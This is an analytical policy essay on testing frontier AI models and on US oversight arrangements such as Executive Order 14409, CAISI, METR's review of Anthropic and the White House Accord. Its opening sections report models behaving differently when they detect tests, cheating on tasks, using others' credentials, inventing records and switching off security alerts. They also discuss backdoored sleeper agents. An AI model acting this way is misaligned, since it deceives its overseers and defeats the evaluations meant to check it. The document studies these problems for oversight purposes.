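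A later OpenAI study, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

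The models' success seems to have depended most on what they took the test's purpose to be. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose did.

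Newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In a quick experiment that November, peralice added a line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Still, together with OpenAI's results, it suggests that evaluators can't correct for test awareness with a fixed adjustment, because the error can be in either direction.

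### How evaluators adjust

Developers have responded by making their tests more realistic. Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, though it accepts that models may notice tests more often than its researchers can detect. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes another method, in which researchers take real conversations from a recent product, remove identifying details, and let the unreleased model continue them.

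Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent, because the tester has to supply responses from the agent's tools. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a second model simulates these responses, and that inconsistencies in them can reveal the test. Another model's writing style may also reveal it. When Li and colleagues regenerated up to nine messages at the end of real conversations, models' judgements still depended on which company's model had written the original.

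OpenAI also gives AI agents a large computing budget to search for misbehaviour, and the agents change the task after each attempt. They caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. Such a search is closer to a tiger team's work than a fixed set of questions is. It finds failures that random trials would probably miss, but it doesn't show how often they happen in ordinary use.

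Comparing test results with real use after release helps with that. In OpenAI's study, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though it gave the wrong rates.

### Evidence from outside the test

To counter hidden triggers, Irvine recommends building a small security kernel that people can check, as the Anderson panel proposed, and controlling who can change the code and the tools that build it. Irvine admits that flaws may remain but expects them to be so hard to exploit that amateurs will give up and organised enemies will turn to traditional spying.

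By 2002, Karger and Schell could cite working security kernels on DEC's VAX and on ordinary PC processors. The large vendors mostly ignored these kernels, and customers said nobody had offered them the choice.

Nobody can yet check a frontier model this way, because no small part of the model enforces the rules. Developers can still apply the idea to the software around the model. A verified sandbox could keep an agent off the internet regardless of any hidden triggers in the agent, but it could not stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice to someone it was supposed to answer.

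Researchers can also look inside the model. In a 2024 follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic used a simple classifier on the backdoored models' internal activity to predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Anthropic has also examined the internal activity of a real product, Mythos 5, and found that the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were wrong while it was taking them.

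The main objection is that a planted behaviour may leave a much clearer trace than one that develops during ordinary training. The signals Heidari and colleagues found were far weaker than those in the backdoored models, and pushing too hard on one model's internal activity made it return empty answers. Outside testers usually can't see a commercial model's internals. Researchers who find no sign of a hidden behaviour may also have looked for the wrong sign.

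Monitoring after release avoids the problem of artificial tests. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed benchmarks can miss failures that appear only in real use or over longer periods. For example, OpenAI found that an agent in its own offices had switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages.

Real use also provides far more trials. After 10 million uses without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate falls to about 3 in 10 million. But if the monitor catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6 in 10 million. OpenAI adds that safeguards that block a model's actions also hide what it would have done without them. The more basic objection is that users and the public bear the risk while the developer gathers this evidence. Developers can't monitor or recall a model once people have downloaded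 its weights.

A safety case is meant to combine all this evidence into a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with support for each step. The developer of a frontier model might argue that the model can't carry out a certain attack, that it wouldn't try, and that monitors would catch it if it did. Weissman described a similar chain of evidence for the Orange Book's higher grades, in which penetration testers looked for breaks.

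The strength of such a case depends on how independent its claims are. If each of the three claims has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If there is a 5% chance that the model understands its tests and monitoring well enough to make all three claims wrong, that chance rises to at least 5%, or 50 times as high. Li and colleagues therefore want developers to report, alongside each test's results, how easily models recognise the test. OpenAI plans to make its auditing agents a core source of evidence for safety cases, but warns that evidence about one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

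Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

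## Who runs the tests, who sees the results and who can act on them

A test can find a serious problem that never gets fixed. One weapons programme fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws its testers had reported. Whether a finding about an AI model leads to a repair depends on who the testers answer to, how long they have, who reads their report and whether anyone can make the developer respond. For tests by the US government, much of this now depends on an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026.

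### Executive Order 14409

In May, CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* described an earlier draft of the order that would have let the government study new models for 90 days before public release. Trump postponed the order hours before its planned announcement, saying he disliked parts of it and worried about competition with China. Some industry officials wanted as little as 14 days, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, and the final order allows up to 30.

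The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up this process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, with help from other agencies, develop classified benchmarks that measure how well a model can hack.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
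3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release. The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release, although press reports often describe them as counted from the public release.

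The benchmarks cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements with developers.

### Independence from developers and from politicians

The NSA is well qualified for this job. It knows how foreign governments break into networks, and it can compare a model's attacks with methods it could never describe in public. AI companies don't fund it. A former federal official told CyberScoop that earlier government testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the developers, who explained what they expected their models to do. The official said agencies now felt ready to test models themselves.

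The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order's wording is less clear. Several agencies develop the benchmarks together, and the sentence giving the director the final decision could refer to the threshold, to individual models or to both. On any reading, nobody outside the government checks the result. The NSA also spies on foreign networks, so it may prefer to keep some of what it learns from a model to itself.

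The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres do long-term research for the government and face restrictions on other work. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. They would assess the models, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services.

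This would probably catch some technical errors, but the centres would be much more independent of the developers than of the government. The Defense Department already pays them, and they work with the agencies whose judgements they would be checking. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost.

CAISI, the civilian testing centre, has had more trouble with politicians than with developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job in April 2026. Some officials attributed the removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down an announcement of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been running the centre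 as well.

In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials who would not give their names, that officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Critics fear that the White House could tone down findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

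Washington had a similar dispute in 1980, when the NSA's director successfully opposed a plan to give computer security evaluation to NIST's predecessor. In both cases the choice was between a civilian agency and one with more expertise and more secrets. The cases differ in what happened next, because the NSA's centre published its criteria and its grades.

### What fits into 30 days

Comparing thirty days with the 33 months that the Multics evaluation took makes the period seem misleadingly short. The Multics evaluators also had to study the system's design, whereas a benchmark measures only what a model does, and testers can run many copies at once. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest network in four days. A frontier model would also be long out of date after 33 months.

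But fast testing depends on having the test ready, and AISI had spent five months building that network. If a new model can do something that nobody has prepared for, 30 days may be too short even to design a good test. Thirty days would also have been too short for the evaluation group METR, which needed 11 weeks for an investigation at Anthropic that autumn. The 90 days in the earlier draft would have been enough for that investigation.

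The developer also needs time to respond. If testers find a serious weakness on day 25, the developer has five days to retrain the model or add a filter, and the testers have to check the repair in the same five days. The order doesn't extend the period in such cases. The developer could choose to delay the release, but that would give its competitors a head start.

Linking access to release leaves another gap. Developers use new models internally before selling them, and an agent with access to the company's systems could do harm there. The order lets a developer discuss a model with the government during development, but the 30 days of access need not begin until release is near.

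### Secret rules and unpublished results

The White House finished the framework for carrying out the order by its August deadline, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The framework was supposed to explain how the government would protect developers' secrets and who could become a trusted partner. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not describe its contents. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and one official said that being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast" something to everyone.

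The next day, staff went over the framework with invited companies. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies outside the process, researchers and allied governments would have to guess at them. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

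CAISI's results had also become harder to see. In June, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order (reprinted in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). CAISI continued testing internally. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's role, and the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser about the reported halt.

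Despite the halt, CAISI and AISI jointly published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. If officials allow reports on Chinese models but not on American ones, the public will get a distorted picture even if every published figure is correct.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Developers could train their models on published test questions. Criminals could use a detailed report to choose a model for a particular attack, or to find a weakness before the developer has fixed it. A foreign government could learn from the benchmarks which kinds of attack the NSA considers most dangerous.

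These reasons justify hiding the questions and the unrepaired flaws. They are much weaker reasons for hiding the rules for choosing trusted partners, or the fact that a model crossed the threshold. The NSA's old centre made a similar distinction when it left details of vulnerabilities out of its public reports. Its example supports publishing procedures and general results. It is a less exact precedent for announcing that a model crossed the threshold, because the Orange Book graded defences, while announcing that a model is unusually good at hacking may attract people who want to steal it.

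CAISI's predecessor had shown in its November 2024 report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it could publish useful results without giving instructions to attackers. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the hacking tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level, and testers got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. Although models are far more dangerous now and the same amount of detail might carry more risk, AISI still publishes results of this kind, including its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

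Secrecy also makes the government harder to hold to account. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Engadget before the signing that an opaque procedure could let an administration use security as a pretext for blocking a model it disliked. Such a procedure could also hide lenient treatment of a favoured company, and outsiders who can't see the rules have no way to detect either abuse.

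### METR at Anthropic

Developers can also keep evidence secret when the tester is a private group. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic invited METR, let it interview staff and gave it internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR depended on the developer's permission, as outside red teams do, although it was not attacking a model.

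METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the range around that estimate was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, Anthropic would make what used to be a year's progress in about nine months, and at the high end in four.

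Outsiders can't do much to narrow that range. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

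Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, increasing the risk that worried METR. His argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was judging whether its own redactions were justified. A government evaluator with a legal right to the data could check that without publishing anything.

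METR has some protection against pressure from developers. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from them, though they give it access to models and free use of them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In May, METR (2026) also publicly criticised part of an Anthropic risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion, because it relied on a survey that was too small and whose questions were too coarse.

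So needing companies' consent did not stop METR from publishing unwelcome findings. It matters more for which companies are examined, because a developer with something to hide can choose not to invite METR. The November findings may also have had some effect. Five days after they came out, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it said it was relying on what it expected from future models.

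### Who can make a developer act

British bank regulators can order an attack test and then supervise the repairs. AI testing under Executive Order 14409 has no equivalent, and a developer can release a model even if the NSA reports that it is dangerous. The comparison is only partly fair, because banks need a regulator's permission to operate and AI developers don't.

But the government has other powers and has used them. In June the administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called this step chaotic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), apparently referring to the same episode, says that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer that joins the voluntary scheme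 therefore has to consider that its test results could lead the government to impose a restriction outside the scheme.

The administration's next step relied on the companies. On 29 September Trump and six AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported the following day. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control:

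- Each company monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from hacking or getting into systems unintentionally.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the work.

CNA (2026) reported that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have its board committee review compliance by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have the standards that the audits would presumably use.

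The Accord has no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, it will have the same reason to pick a lenient one that vendors have when they pay for product evaluations. An auditor could also satisfy the Accord's wording by inspecting records, without anyone attacking the controls to test them. By November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

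The companies have also promised outside testing before. Several developers committed to it under President Biden in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The main additions in 2026 are the board committee and the dates, which will at least let outsiders see whether a company has missed a deadline.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. California has passed laws for validating AI auditors, which could make it harder for developers to hire unqualified ones. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, carry out and document adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. Developers can run these tests themselves, but the European Commission can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and order the developer to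 restrict or withdraw it.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | If the developer refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies | No penalty under the order |
| White House Accord | An external auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| Illinois audit law, from 2028 | An independent auditor | The developer breaks state law |
| EU AI Act | The developer, with possible checks by the Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

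None of these arrangements requires a developer to get official approval before each release. The European Commission's powers come closest to those of bank regulators, but it would normally use them after a model was already on sale.

### Voluntary or compulsory testing

The best argument for voluntary testing is that good tests need a lot of help from the developer. CAISI often receives versions of models without safeguards, and METR got internal data and interviews that it had no legal right to demand. A company that resented a compulsory test could hand over the minimum and have its lawyers answer the questions. Laws also change slowly, so a test written into law in 2024 might still use puzzles that every frontier model can now solve easily.

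Mandatory testing looks better than voluntary testing when a developer has a reason to refuse. A company that suspects its model will do badly has the most to lose from a test, and a voluntary scheme lets it opt out. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Competition can discourage even careful companies from taking part. If one developer gives the government 30 days to test a model before release and a rival releases a similar model immediately, the first developer loses a month of sales. A rule that applied to both would remove that disadvantage, though not against developers abroad.

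Opponents of compulsory testing also worry that it would let officials block models for political reasons. Voluntary testing does not prevent this, since the government restricted Claude Fable 5 while its testing scheme was voluntary. Published criteria and a right of appeal would protect developers better, and both would be easier to get from a law than from an unpublished framework.

The case for requiring developers to let outsiders test their models is much stronger than the case for requiring models to pass those tests before release. Mandatory access would mostly extend what the leading companies already do to those that might refuse. To require a pass, regulators would have to choose a score above which a model is too dangerous to release, and evaluators don't yet know how to translate scores into real harm reliably enough for that. A wrong threshold could keep useful models off the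 market or give a dangerous one official approval.

Compulsory access would also cost the government money, and the order relies on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service notes that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create a target for attackers. A testing centre with $10 million a year would struggle to examine every important model and protect what it learned.

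Congress has not settled the matter. One bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. Another, the FRONTIER Act, includes independent outside evaluation. The Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law.
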